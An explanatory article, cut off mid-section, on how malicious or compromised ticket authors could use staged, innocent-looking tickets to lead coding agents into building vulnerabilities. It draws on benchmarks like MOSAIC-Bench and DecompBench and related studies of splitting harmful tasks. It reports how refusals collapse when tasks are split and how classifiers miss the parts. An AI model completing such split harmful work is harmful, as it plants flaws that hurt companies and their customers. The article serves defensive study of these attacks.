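# Compromised ticket authors and coding agents: harmful software built by an AI that is never told the purpose

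## How does a ticket become software when an AI does the work?

Software teams plan their work in tickets, short written work items that usually request a new feature or report a bug. Teams keep them in a tracker such as Jira or GitHub Issues, and the tickets a team plans to work through are its backlog. Until recently, a human programmer picked up each ticket and wrote the code. Teams now give many tickets to coding agents, AI systems that read a task, edit a codebase, run commands and propose the finished change.

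This arrangement makes the ticket author, the person who writes the tickets, more important. A malicious ticket author, or an intruder using a ticket author's account, could ask an agent for work that results in harmful software without saying what the work is for. Whether that succeeds depends on how an ordinary ticket becomes running software, what the agent knows while it works, and who looks at the result.

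### One ticket, from backlog to release

In a harmless case, an online shop shows British customers delivery dates in American order, with the month first. A support worker hears the complaint and writes a ticket with a title and a description of what customers see and what they should see. A product manager or lead developer ranks it against the rest of the backlog. Few teams have anyone formally approve the wording.

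Next, somebody assigns the ticket. On GitHub, the largest platform for hosting code, a developer opens the ticket (called an "issue") and picks GitHub's agent, Copilot, from the list of possible assignees. The developer can add a note about coding patterns, files to change or tests to run. For teams that plan their work elsewhere, GitHub lists integrations with Jira, Linear, Azure Boards and other tools. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a team can also have the agent start automatically whenever someone opens an issue, without anyone assigning it. Other companies' agents can do the same job. GitHub's *Periodic code scanning of inactive repositories* (2026), a page of product notices, lists Claude and OpenAI Codex among the agents that work directly inside repositories, which hold a project's code and its history.

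Copilot then creates a branch, a parallel version of the code that can be edited without changing the main version, and opens a draft pull request with a link back to the ticket. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, describes this sequence in *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*. A pull request is a proposed change that waits for review before it joins the main code. The agent works in a temporary environment behind a firewall, where it can explore the code, edit it and run automated tests. For the date bug, it might find the function that formats dates, change a few lines, add a test with a British customer and run the whole test suite. According to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, the agent can access only the repository where it is creating the pull request, and it can push changes only to branches with its own prefix,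 never to the default branch.

The agent produces a diff, the exact lines that the change adds and removes. (A cumulative diff covers several changes together.) When Copilot finishes, it requests a review from the person who assigned the issue. A reviewer reads the diff, asks for corrections if needed, and approves or rejects it. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) separates five roles that the pull request combines. A pull request groups changes for testing and merging, gives reviewers a place to inspect them, records why someone made the change, records who proposed and who approved it, and lets people without write access contribute.

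After approval, somebody merges the change into the main code. Teams can set branch protections, rules that block a merge until the required people have approved and the tests have passed, and GitHub applies existing protections to Copilot's work too. To release the change, the team builds the software and installs it on its servers or ships it to customers. In many companies, an automated pipeline does this soon after the merge. Even a small diff can have large consequences. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) studies configuration files that define servers, networks and access rights, and points out that a change to such a file can open a network path or grant a permission once it takes effect.

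Rights differ from team to team, but a common arrangement looks like this:

| Item | Who writes it | Who approves it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Product managers, support staff, developers; on many public projects, anyone with an account | Often nobody, though a manager or lead sets its priority | The team; everyone, if the project is public |
| Assignment to an agent | A team member with rights in the repository, or an automation | Usually nobody further | The team, in the ticket's history |
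| Diff and pull request | The agent | A reviewer with write access | Everyone who can read the repository |
| Merge and release | A developer with write access, or a pipeline | Whoever the branch protections require | The team; customers see only the finished product |

More people can write tickets than can contribute at any other stage, including many who can't merge code, and tickets get the fewest checks.

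### What the agent knows when it starts

Unlike a programmer, an agent that fixes the date bug on Tuesday often does not remember Monday's ticket. A language model works from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and Anthropic states in the documentation for its agent Claude Code that each session begins with a fresh one. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot works in a temporary environment and receives the issue's title, description and existing comments when it is assigned the issue, but does not see comments added later. Earlier work therefore reaches a new session mainly as code already in the repository, where it looks the same as code written by anyone else.

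Some coding agents keep notes between sessions. Claude Code starts every conversation by loading files of standing instructions written by people, along with an "auto memory" of notes that Claude keeps based on a user's corrections and preferences. GitHub's Copilot Memory similarly stores facts about a repository and a user's coding preferences. Such notes can carry a team's habits from one session to the next, but they are not a history of who asked for what and why. An agent with access to the project's past changes could also read those, but it would have little reason to for a ticket about date formats.

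Human colleagues can also lose track of how a change was made. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents in which companies, maintainers and developers discussed the strain that agents put on pull requests. Of these, 22 described lost provenance as a problem, meaning that nobody keeps the prompts, actions and decisions behind the code. Some tools now keep these records; the company Entire, for example, saves the transcript, the prompts and the agent's tool calls alongside each change. None of the 22 documents reports a test of whether such records help a reviewer find defects.

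### Vulnerabilities and threat models

The date bug is an annoyance, but a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software's owner never meant to allow, such as reading other customers' records or running commands on the company's server. Most vulnerabilities are honest mistakes. Someone can also plant one deliberately, and the code may look the same either way.

Coding agents make security mistakes often enough that a planted flaw would sit among accidental ones. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 agent-written pull requests that dealt with security, from data up to August 2025. The study ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns, on each project before and after the change. In 104 cases, or 15.4%, the change introduced at least one new warning. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik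 and Jadliwala, 2026) used a broader measure, the "security smell", which is a sign of possible weakness but not a confirmed vulnerability. It found at least one smell in 38.9% of 4,022 agent pull requests. Most of the smells concerned the integrity of a project's software supply chain. Human collaborators, however, had introduced 67.6% of the genuine leaked secrets, such as passwords, found in these agent-assisted projects.

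Security specialists analyse deliberate harm with a threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what access the attacker has, what the attacker wants, who the victim would be, and who is in a position to defend. For a stolen company laptop, the attacker is a thief, the access is physical possession, the goal is the files on the disk, the victim is the company, and the defender is its IT department. A defence that works in one threat model can be worthless in another. Encrypting the disk protects the files from the thief, but not from a colleague who knows the password, because the colleague has a different kind of access.

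### How agents learn to refuse

The agent itself is one possible defense in the ticket workflow. A language model is first trained to predict text from a large body of writing and code, and after that stage alone it would write malware about as readily as a date formatter. Developers then train it on example conversations, including some in which the example response declines a harmful request. In a later stage, people or other AI models compare alternative responses against written guidelines, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The preferred response is to refuse a request to build ransomware but to help with one that only sounds alarming, since an agent that refused every task mentioning a password would be useless to programmers. Many developers also add classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs.

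Safeguards against harmful requests rely on the wording of the request, any purpose the user gives, the surrounding code and the results of the commands the model runs. A request for ransomware is plainly harmful even without a stated purpose. But most tickets state no purpose beyond the feature or the fix, and developers do not want an agent to require one before making a small change such as correcting a date.

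### How much agents write, and who checks it

The largest count comes from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), an annual report drawn from the platform's own records, which counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's draft. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that these made up more than 40% of all pull requests, up from 17% in March. GitHub sells a coding agent and has an interest in large numbers, but this is a count of activity rather than a survey of opinion. It covers only agents that GitHub can detect, so the true share may be higher (Rojas, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, 2026). It also measures who wrote the first draft of a pull request, not the share of all code that agents wrote.

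The figure is lower for widely used open-source software. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) tracked about a million critical repositories and found that agents co-authored 2% of pull requests in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026. Some of the gap may come from GitHub's later count and some from different detection methods. Detection is hard because many developers submit an agent's work under their own names. Barrak and colleagues examined 349,156 infrastructure pull requests opened between January 2025 and May 2026. They found traces of an agent in 12.3% of those that looked human, after excluding the ones from simple automation bots.

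Projects accept much of this work. In the same data, maintainers merged 87.4% of the pull requests with undisclosed agent involvement and 78.9% of the human ones. Within any one repository, though, they merged the undisclosed agent work slightly less often than human work, by 4.0 percentage points. The higher overall rate therefore seems to come from undisclosed agent use being more common in projects that merge most pull requests anyway. The rate was lower for security-related changes. Maintainers had merged 52.4% of the 675 that Rabbi and colleagues studied.

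The number of agent pull requests that a human reviewed is harder to establish. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) describes 33,596 agent pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, all in public repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). Of these, 39.7% received a review or a comment from an account other than the author's, and 24.2% received a formal review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues that similarly found no record of human review on 61.4% of agent pull requests. Both studies' figures include changes that nobody merged. They also leave out some informal checking, because several agents open pull requests through the account of the developer who launched them, and there is no record when a developer reads the diff without commenting.

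*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked only merged pull requests in public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged work had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human work, which held steady at about 14%. However, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agent pull requests, while 21.5% of human ones had a similarly narrow review. Agarwal and colleagues warn that agent work gets more independent review than human work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. The second definition is safer for analysing attacks through tickets, because the person who invoked the agent may be the attacker.

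Nearly all of this evidence comes from public code, and most companies keep their code and backlogs private. The main figure from inside companies is from a vendor, Faros AI, which compared periods of low and high AI use across organisations with 22,000 developers and reported a 31.3% rise in pull requests merged without any review. Treude and Baltes, who relay that number, caution that some teams now review changes in their conversations with the agent, which leaves no comment on the pull request. The measured rate could therefore keep rising even if someone read every change.

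## Who is the attacker, and what does the coding agent know?

*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) defines this threat model most exactly. The attacker is the ticket author, who may be a compromised product manager or engineer, or a malicious insider. This person can write to the backlog and never expresses harmful intent to the coding agent. The agent is deceived into building the vulnerability by following tickets that look routine. The defender is another AI system, which reviews the cumulative diff. Steinberg and Gal do not name a victim, but the victims would be the company that runs the software and its customers.

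MOSAIC-Bench is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) made up of 199 series of three staged tickets each. Staged tickets look ordinary, but their combined result is a vulnerability.

### The four conditions

The definition has four conditions: the attacker can write tickets, no harmful intent reaches the agent, the agent is deceived, and the harm appears only in the combined result. If any one of these is missing, the problem is different and needs different defences.

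Write access to the backlog is a modest privilege, and many people who have it cannot change any code. An attacker without it has to plant text where the agent will find it during someone else's task, which is prompt injection. An attacker with more access, such as a developer who can merge changes, could write the flaw by hand and would need the agent only to save labour. The distinction between outsiders and ticket authors is less clear on public projects where an agent starts on new issues automatically, because a stranger can in effect be a ticket author. Steinberg and Gal's attackers, however, all write from a trusted position on the team.

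Unlike someone who openly asks for malware, the ticket author in this threat model never tells the agent the harmful purpose. Stating it would give the agent a reason to refuse, and its safety training would apply. Steinberg and Gal say this condition separates their work from four earlier studies of decomposition, which means splitting a harmful goal into parts that each look harmless. By their account, the user in those studies expresses harmful intent and attacks the model directly. Steinberg and Gal also discarded any series of tickets that worked only because of special wording aimed at the agent, so the remaining tickets have to succeed as plain engineering requests.

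The agent is deceived in that it doesn't know the ticket author's purpose, but it may know the facts that make the code unsafe. By the third ticket, the other pieces of the flaw are already in the repository, where the agent can read them. In the standard test, the agent takes each ticket in a new session, with no memory of the earlier ones. It doesn't have to forget them to count as deceived, though. Steinberg and Gal also ran the tickets in one continuous session, and the attack still often worked. Not knowing the purpose removes the agent's main reason to refuse, but the agent can still do the task in a safe way, which is known as hardening. A careful programmer might do this after noticing the danger, without suspecting anybody.

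An agent that worked out the purpose and built the flaw anyway would be a different problem. Giving it more information would not help, because it would be willing to build the flaw even knowing the purpose. An agent that planted flaws for its own reasons would also be a different problem, because it would not need a malicious author.

Steinberg and Gal tested the last condition directly. A program attacked the running application after the first ticket, after the first two, and after all three, and they kept a series only if the first two attacks failed and the third succeeded. Of about 400 candidate series, 199 passed this test and met five other requirements. About a quarter of the rejections were for series that split the work in places where no real team would. The test shows that the first two tickets are harmless when completed in order. It does not cover the third ticket alone, for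 which the evidence is their own judgement that no single ticket contains the whole exploit.

They also had five outside reviewers with professional coding experience check whether the tickets looked innocent. The reviewers read the 21 series that AI reviewers had approved most often, and at least 80% of the human judgements were that nothing looked suspicious. The authors relied on their own screening for the other 178 series.

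If a single ticket contained the whole flaw, anyone who checked that ticket or its diff would have all the evidence. With staged tickets, someone has to look at several changes together to find the flaw, but many teams review each change separately.

### A malicious employee or a stolen account

"Compromised" in this definition could mean that an intruder has taken over a product manager's account and writes tickets under the manager's name without the manager's knowledge. It could also mean that somebody has bribed or threatened the product manager, who then writes the tickets knowing that they serve somebody else's ends.

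Official definitions of an insider are broad enough to apply to both. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources, and an insider threat as the threat that such a person will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, has a similar definition. Its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (seventh edition; Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) describes an insider threat as the potential for someone with present or past authorised access to critical assets to use it, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could hurt the organisation.

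Malice used to be more prominent in definitions of insider threat. A presentation by the CERT Insider Threat Center (2011) described the malicious insider as someone who "intentionally exceeded or misused" their access. Gardner and colleagues note that CERT has since updated its definition of the threat to include unintentional harm. Before changing its own definitions, Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) reviewed the literature and found that most definitions in it depend on access and do not mention malice.

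A malicious employee who writes staged tickets is an insider under all of these definitions. CISA classifies a contractor who writes them as a third-party threat, and an employee recruited by a criminal group as a collusive threat. Both CISA and CERT also count people who used to have access as insiders. This matters because a ticket can wait in the backlog for months, and its author may have left the company by the time an agent picks it up.

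The owner of a stolen account may be an insider, but the intruder using it is not, since nobody authorised the intruder's access. CERT Insider Threat Team's *Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014) defines an unintentional insider threat as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who causes harm, or makes it more likely, without meaning to. One of the report's categories covers outsiders who trick someone into giving up a password, for example through a phishing email, and then use it to get in. Of the 110 unintentional cases CERT had collected, 44 began with phishing or a similar trick. These figures do not show how common stolen accounts are, because they cover only publicly reported cases and, according to the report, organisations are reluctant to disclose such incidents.

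A product manager who falls for a phishing email is therefore an unintentional insider, and the person writing the tickets is an outsider. The term "unintentional insider" fits less well if the thief got the password without the manager's involvement, such as through a breach at another company.

The coding agent cannot tell these situations apart, because the tickets arrive under the same name in the same tracker. People have trouble too. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Rex Booth, the chief information security officer at the identity-security company SailPoint, says it is "incredibly difficult" to distinguish malice from a mistake or a compromised account when someone uses legitimate credentials.

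The difference between a stolen account and a malicious employee matters most once a team suspects something. If the account was stolen, its real owner can go through recent tickets and identify the ones they did not write, and resetting the password then shuts the intruder out. A malicious employee knows the product and the reviewers, can defend each ticket in a meeting, and keeps access until the company removes it.

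Current guidance on insiders does not cover deceived AI agents. CISA revised its main guide for insider-threat programmes on September 9, 2026, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI is about people using it to manipulate or deceive. In the ticket attack, a person deceives the AI system instead. Booth would extend the term "insider" to AI agents that operate inside a company, but CISA's definition is limited to persons, and calling the agent an insider would draw attention away from the human who wrote the tickets.

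### The confused deputy

Computer security has long called a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority a "confused deputy". *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into executable form, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write files in a system directory so that it could collect usage statistics, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote it and the billing information was lost.

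The compiler had the right to change the billing file, even though the user did not. Hardy blames the fact that the compiler drew its authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it. It "serves two masters" and had no way to state whose authority it was using for a particular file. His solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a token for the output file, so a user without a token for the billing file could not direct output there.

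Like the compiler, the coding agent has authority that the person using it may lack. A product manager usually cannot edit the codebase, but the agent can, so a product manager who writes a ticket is using the agent's authority. The bug Hardy describes also resembles staged tickets, because it came from combining decisions that were each sensible on their own. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it, and became dangerous only when the company later gave the compiler its extra permission.

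The comparison fails because Tymshare's users were not entitled to change the billing file, whereas a ticket author is supposed to request changes to the product and the agent is supposed to make them. Hardy's remedy would therefore either block legitimate tickets or let malicious ones through. If the agent could act only with rights the ticket author already had, a product manager with no right to edit code could not get a typo fixed. If every ticket carried the right to edit the code it concerned, malicious tickets would carry that right too. Limiting the agent's authority is still useful because it keeps a bad ticket from reaching other repositories or the company's servers, but it cannot separate a good change to the product from a bad one. And when the attacker is an engineer who can already edit the code, the agent has no extra authority for them to misuse.

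### The innocent agent

Criminal law has dealt with a similar arrangement among people. Someone who persuades an unsuspecting courier to deliver a poisoned cake is guilty of the poisoning, and the courier, whom lawyers call an innocent agent, is not. Section 306 of Pennsylvania's criminal code, *Liability for conduct of another; complicity*, makes a person accountable for another's conduct if, with the state of mind the offence requires, "he causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in such conduct". The rule also appears in the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for state legislatures. The treatise section *§ 30.09 Model Penal Code* calls it an accepted principle that a person is guilty of a crime committed through an "innocent instrumentality".

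This doctrine describes who is to blame in the ticket attack well. The ticket author has the guilty purpose, and the agent, which knows nothing of it, does the work. The doctrine can also cover an employee who writes the tickets under threat. Colorado Code's *§ 18-1-602. Behavior of Another* (2022) includes in its definition of an "innocent person" someone who is not guilty of the offence because of duress, so the blame would pass to whoever made the threat.

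As law, the doctrine does not fit software. The *Model Penal Code* defines a "person" as any natural person and, where relevant, a corporation or similar body, and it defines an act as a bodily movement. A coding agent is not such a person and has no body. This would not excuse the attacker, because the Pennsylvania statute also covers offences that people commit by their own conduct, and a prosecutor could treat the agent as a tool, like a script the attacker had run. This reading is based on the statutes' wording, and courts may take a different view. The doctrine fits the human reviewer better, because a developer who approves and merges the change in good faith is a person who acts without a guilty purpose.

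The doctrine is also of limited practical use to a software team, because it assigns blame after the harm and depends on proving what the author intended. That could be very hard with staged tickets, because an honest author might have written the same ones.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

Suppose a product manager writes those tickets honestly, unaware that together they create a vulnerability. This falls outside the threat model because there is no attacker, although CISA would count it as an accidental or negligent insider threat. The agent sees exactly what it would see in an attack and would produce the same result, so Steinberg and Gal's measurements also apply to honest tickets of the same kind. The measurements do not show how often honest backlogs contain such a series. Steinberg and Gal selected theirs because they work, and they warn against treating their success rates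 as a base rate for ordinary tickets. The case gives defenders a reason to check the code, because that can catch the flaw whatever the author intended, while a background check on the author would find nothing wrong.

A single ticket that asks for a weak design is a more borderline case. The author is malicious and gives no purpose, but the whole flaw is visible in one request. A broad definition, which requires only that the agent never learns the purpose, would include it. Steinberg and Gal's definition excludes it, and they rejected candidates in which one ticket gave the exploit away. Their study does include a similar case as a comparison, in which one request describes the entire change in technical terms. Agents tested this way mostly refused or wrote a safe version. Evidence about staged tickets is therefore not a sound basis for predicting how agents respond to a single one.

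In this attack, the agent does not learn the ticket's true purpose. If an insider reveals it, the attack becomes an ordinary harmful request from someone who works at the company. The ticket author can still give plenty of reasons for the work. An author who gives a false, innocent business reason has not expressed any harmful intent, and the agent is, if anything, more deceived than if the ticket gave no reason.

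Finally, a ticket might contain hidden commands, which the agent reads but a person looking at the ticket does not see. The attacker may be the same employee, but the method is prompt injection because the agent does something that the visible ticket does not request. Imagining a human programmer who works from the ticket as it appears on the screen helps distinguish this method from staged tickets. The programmer could build the same vulnerability by following staged tickets, but would not see or carry out hidden commands, so that attack would fail.

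### A flawed product or a harmful program

"Harmful software" can mean a useful product with a vulnerability in it, or a program built to do harm, such as spyware. The direct evidence concerns the first kind. Steinberg and Gal's 199 series all plant vulnerabilities in web applications, and none involves asking an agent to build malware. The series use ten codebases in five programming languages, though two of the codebases have only three series each. The flaws belong to 31 classes in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The benchmark has no mobile apps, operating systems or software for embedded devices.

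A product with a planted vulnerability does what its customers expect until someone exploits the flaw, so the attacker or an accomplice has to come back and use it. Spyware does its damage by working as designed, and its victims are usually outside the team that made it. If the whole company takes part in the plan, no insider is betraying an employer, and there is no honest reviewer to catch the result.

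It may also be harder to keep the agent ignorant of the purpose when the whole program is harmful. If an online shop has one planted flaw, every ticket still makes sense as work on a shop. A repository that is gradually turning into spyware contains more and more evidence of its purpose, and an agent that reads the code before editing it could notice. But many harmful programs share most of their parts with legitimate ones, such as the tools that IT departments use to manage staff computers remotely. Success rates from web applications cannot show which of these factors matters more.

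## How does it differ from asking an AI directly for harmful code?

Most research on the misuse of AI models concerns users who try to get something harmful from the model. Some ask for it openly, while others use decomposition, asking for the parts separately and combining the results themselves. A ticket author also splits the work, and a staged ticket can look to a coding agent much like one part of a split request. The differences lie outside the agent, in where the finished code goes and who could notice what it does.

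### Who knows, who receives and who is harmed

A phishing kit is a fake login page and an email that lures people to it. When a user asks a model for one, the request shows what the user wants, and the model can refuse. A user who asks for the parts in separate conversations keeps the purpose hidden. If either approach works, the user gets the kit, and the victims are usually strangers.

A ticket author has to deceive colleagues as well as the agent, because colleagues read the same tickets and one of them may review the code. The agent delivers its work to the team's repository, so the attacker may never receive a copy.

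| | Open request | Split request | Staged tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the purpose | The user and, from the request, the model | The user | The ticket author |
| Who receives the product | The user | The user, who assembles the parts | The software team |
| Who is harmed | Usually outsiders | Usually outsiders | The company that runs the software, and its customers |
| Who could see the whole pattern | The model and its provider, in one message | The provider, if it can connect the user's conversations | The team, in its tracker and repository |

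The last row matters most for defence. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that unfold over several messages, concludes that how an attacker arranges the harmful intent determines whether a monitor has to see one message, a whole conversation or several conversations together. A user who splits a request can also spread the parts across new accounts or rival AI companies, and then no single company holds them all. Staged tickets only work if their code ends up in one codebase, so the team always has all of them.

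### Harm taken out and harm put in

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) studies a user who gathers harmful material from an AI over many sessions, and describes the ticket attack in Steinberg and Gal's benchmark as running in the opposite direction. The harm *Magnet* studies is "extracted out of" the AI system and builds up only in the attacker's possession, whereas the ticket attack's harm is "deposited into" a shared codebase that the defender controls, where a reviewer can in principle read the cumulative diff and judge the change as a whole.

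Extracted harm is mainly a problem for the AI company, which has to work out from scattered conversations what a user has collected. (Isak and Dressman propose a detector for this.) Deposited harm is mainly a problem for the software team, which can read, run and test the product. The team also has more time, because an AI company cannot take back an answer that a user has copied, whereas a team can find and remove a flaw weeks after the merge, and the attack fails if nobody has exploited the flaw by then.

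A team that reviews each pull request in isolation loses this advantage, because it sees roughly as much as an AI company that checks each conversation in isolation.

The distinction between extracted and deposited harm also does not match the type of attacker perfectly. A company that builds spyware may well write tickets for it, but the harm is extracted because no honest defender controls the code. A user who directs an agent inside somebody else's systems can deposit harm without writing a ticket, for example by falsifying records in a company's database, where an auditor could find them.

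### How researchers came to study decomposition

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "mosaic prompts" for an attack in which a user asks a model for several permitted outputs in separate contexts and combines them into something the developer forbids. One of the paper's examples is ransomware, because its functions can be harmless on their own. The user has to know how the parts fit together, or learn it from the model. Since every output is permitted, a filter that checks outputs one at a time will let them all through, however accurate it is.

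Glukhov and colleagues also argued that a filter could fail even when it sees the whole program. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide from a program's description whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. They acknowledged that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but pointed to virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too. They recommended treating misuse as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring, instead of relying on better classifiers.

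Steinberg and Gal's benchmark has a similar name, MOSAIC-Bench, but its "MOSAIC" stands for "Malicious Objectives Sequenced As Innocuous Compliance". The attacker in the benchmark does not have to collect and assemble the pieces, because the agent does that in the repository.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studied attackers who use more than one model. The attacker gives the difficult, harmless part of a task to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy, harmful part to a weak model that complies but cannot do difficult work.

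They tested this on 300 tasks that called for working code with a deliberate vulnerability. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded, and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded 2.0% of the time, but the two together succeeded 42.7% of the time. Splitting the task made little difference when one model did both parts, as Claude 3 Opus still never succeeded and Llama 2 70B succeeded only 3.3% of the time. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4 judged the results and another AI model generated the programming questions, but this can't easily explain such a large gap.

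Claude 3 Opus produced nothing harmful in the successful attacks. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse without producing harmful output. Their attacker needed a weaker model because one part of the task still looked harmful and Claude 3 Opus refused it. With staged tickets, every part looks harmless, so a single strong agent can do them all.

Some attackers want knowledge and have no use for a program. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much such an attacker can learn from harmless answers. They used multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. A small model played the attacker and answered each question before and after it had questioned a larger model. If p₀ is the probability that the small model gave to the correct answer beforehand, and p₁ the probability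 afterwards, the leakage is

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

The logarithm grows with the ratio between the two probabilities. Multiplying by p₁ keeps trivial gains from counting for much. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores a hundred times as high as one from 0.001 to 0.009, although both are ninefold. On the biology questions, with Mistral 7B as the attacker, harmless sub-questions scored 0.95 for leakage. A standard jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, scored 0.43 and set off the safety filters more often. The difference on the chemistry questions was smaller and, for Mistral 7B, not statistically significant.

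Glukhov and colleagues also proved that any defence that limits this kind of leakage makes the model less useful to honest users. A software team that inspects its own code faces a milder version of this trade-off, because it can reject one dangerous combination of changes and still accept the same kinds of change elsewhere.

### When the same task arrives in pieces

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested decomposition on agents that carry out tasks themselves. Their benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks set in working business software, such as databases, chat and cloud storage. Nearly half of the tasks involve tampering with audit records or financial crime. The researchers gave seven agents every task both whole and split into parts, six on average. They cleared the agent's conversation history between parts, so earlier work carried over only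 as changes in the software.

| Agent | Refused whole task | Refused split task | Full success, whole | Full success, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
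| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Six of the agents refused 88.3–96.4% of the tasks when given them whole but only 5.5–16.6% when the tasks were split, even though refusing any one part counted as refusing the task. They fully succeeded, passing every check on the outcome, on at most 2.8% of the whole tasks and 42.7–68.3% of the split ones. Qwen3-Coder-30B was the exception because it refused few tasks even when they were whole. Screening each part separately would not have helped much, because three models built to flag harmful requests labelled 96.5–97.3% of the parts as harmless.

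Most of the remaining failures were execution errors, such as malformed commands. Refusals accounted for at most 32.1% of the failed split tasks. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded less often than smaller models in the same families. They also refused more often, but Kothamasu and colleagues attribute their failures to overthinking. If that is right, their lower success rates mostly don't reflect better safety and could rise as agents become more reliable.

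An attacker needs a capable agent. As a control, Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusal training removed. It completed none of them, though it never refused.

The size of the effect also depends on the tasks. Kothamasu and colleagues designed the DecompBench tasks to be plainly harmful when whole and to split cleanly. They also ran 365 tasks from MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark not built for this purpose, and found a much smaller effect. Splitting those tasks lowered GPT-5-mini's refusal rate from 46.0% to 24.4% and raised its success rate from 32.6% to 48.5%.

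DecompBench's split tasks differ from its whole tasks in both wording and delivery, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of separate sessions. Isak and Dressman tested delivery alone by sending the same parts in one message, in successive messages of one conversation, or each to a new agent in a separate session. Nine models each attempted two goals, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, 20 times per delivery method, for 1,080 runs in total. An attempt counted as a success if the combined results earned at least half the points on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% with one message, 26% with successive messages and 37.4% with separate sessions.

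Separate sessions doubled the success rate, even though the attacker asked for the same things. Isak and Dressman suggest that a model recognises the purpose more easily when it sees all the parts together. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures as the parts moved further apart.

Splitting the work did not meaningfully raise the success rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on every item of the incendiary-device checklist under all three kinds of delivery, but it refused only 16.6% of DecompBench's split tasks. Protection in one area evidently does not guarantee it in another. Two goals are too few to rank models, and Isak and Dressman describe their 50% threshold as a convention, so the direction of the average is more informative than the exact figures.

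Steinberg and Gal found a similar gap for staged tickets. Four agents produced vulnerable code in at most 20.4% of cases when a single request described the whole change.

### Requests that never state a purpose

A user can also leave out the purpose without splitting the work. In *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* (ACM Conference on AI and Agentic Systems, 2026), Xu, Feng and colleagues generated about 2,200 cybersecurity requests that describe technical operations and never mention a harmful aim. A panel of AI models checked that fulfilling each request would still give an attacker a harmful capability.

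In tests of nine agents, safety varied widely from one area of cybersecurity to another, so a good result in one area is weak evidence of safety in the others. Checking each step while the agent worked caught significantly more harmful requests than relying on the agent to refuse at the start, but it still missed some. Having the agent predict its steps and their likely consequences before acting achieved a meaningful part of that improvement with fewer resources.

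Like a ticket author, the user in this study keeps the purpose private. But each request contains the whole harmful operation, so an agent that thinks through the consequences has the information it needs to recognize the harm. An agent working on the first two staged tickets has no harmful result to foresee. The method could help with the third ticket if the agent also considers the code already in the repository.

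### Do better models make splitting more dangerous?

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, prove a bound that connects the danger of split requests to how well a model has learned from its training data. An attacker asks *k* permitted questions in separate sessions and combines the answers. Three quantities describe the situation:

- R is the probability that the combined answers form something forbidden.
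- S is the same probability for an ideal model that has learned the patterns in the training data perfectly.
- Δ is the real model's excess loss on permitted questions. It measures how far the model's answers are from the ideal model's, and is zero if they match.

If all the questions come from the same distribution, then

|R − S| ≤ √(kΔ / 2)

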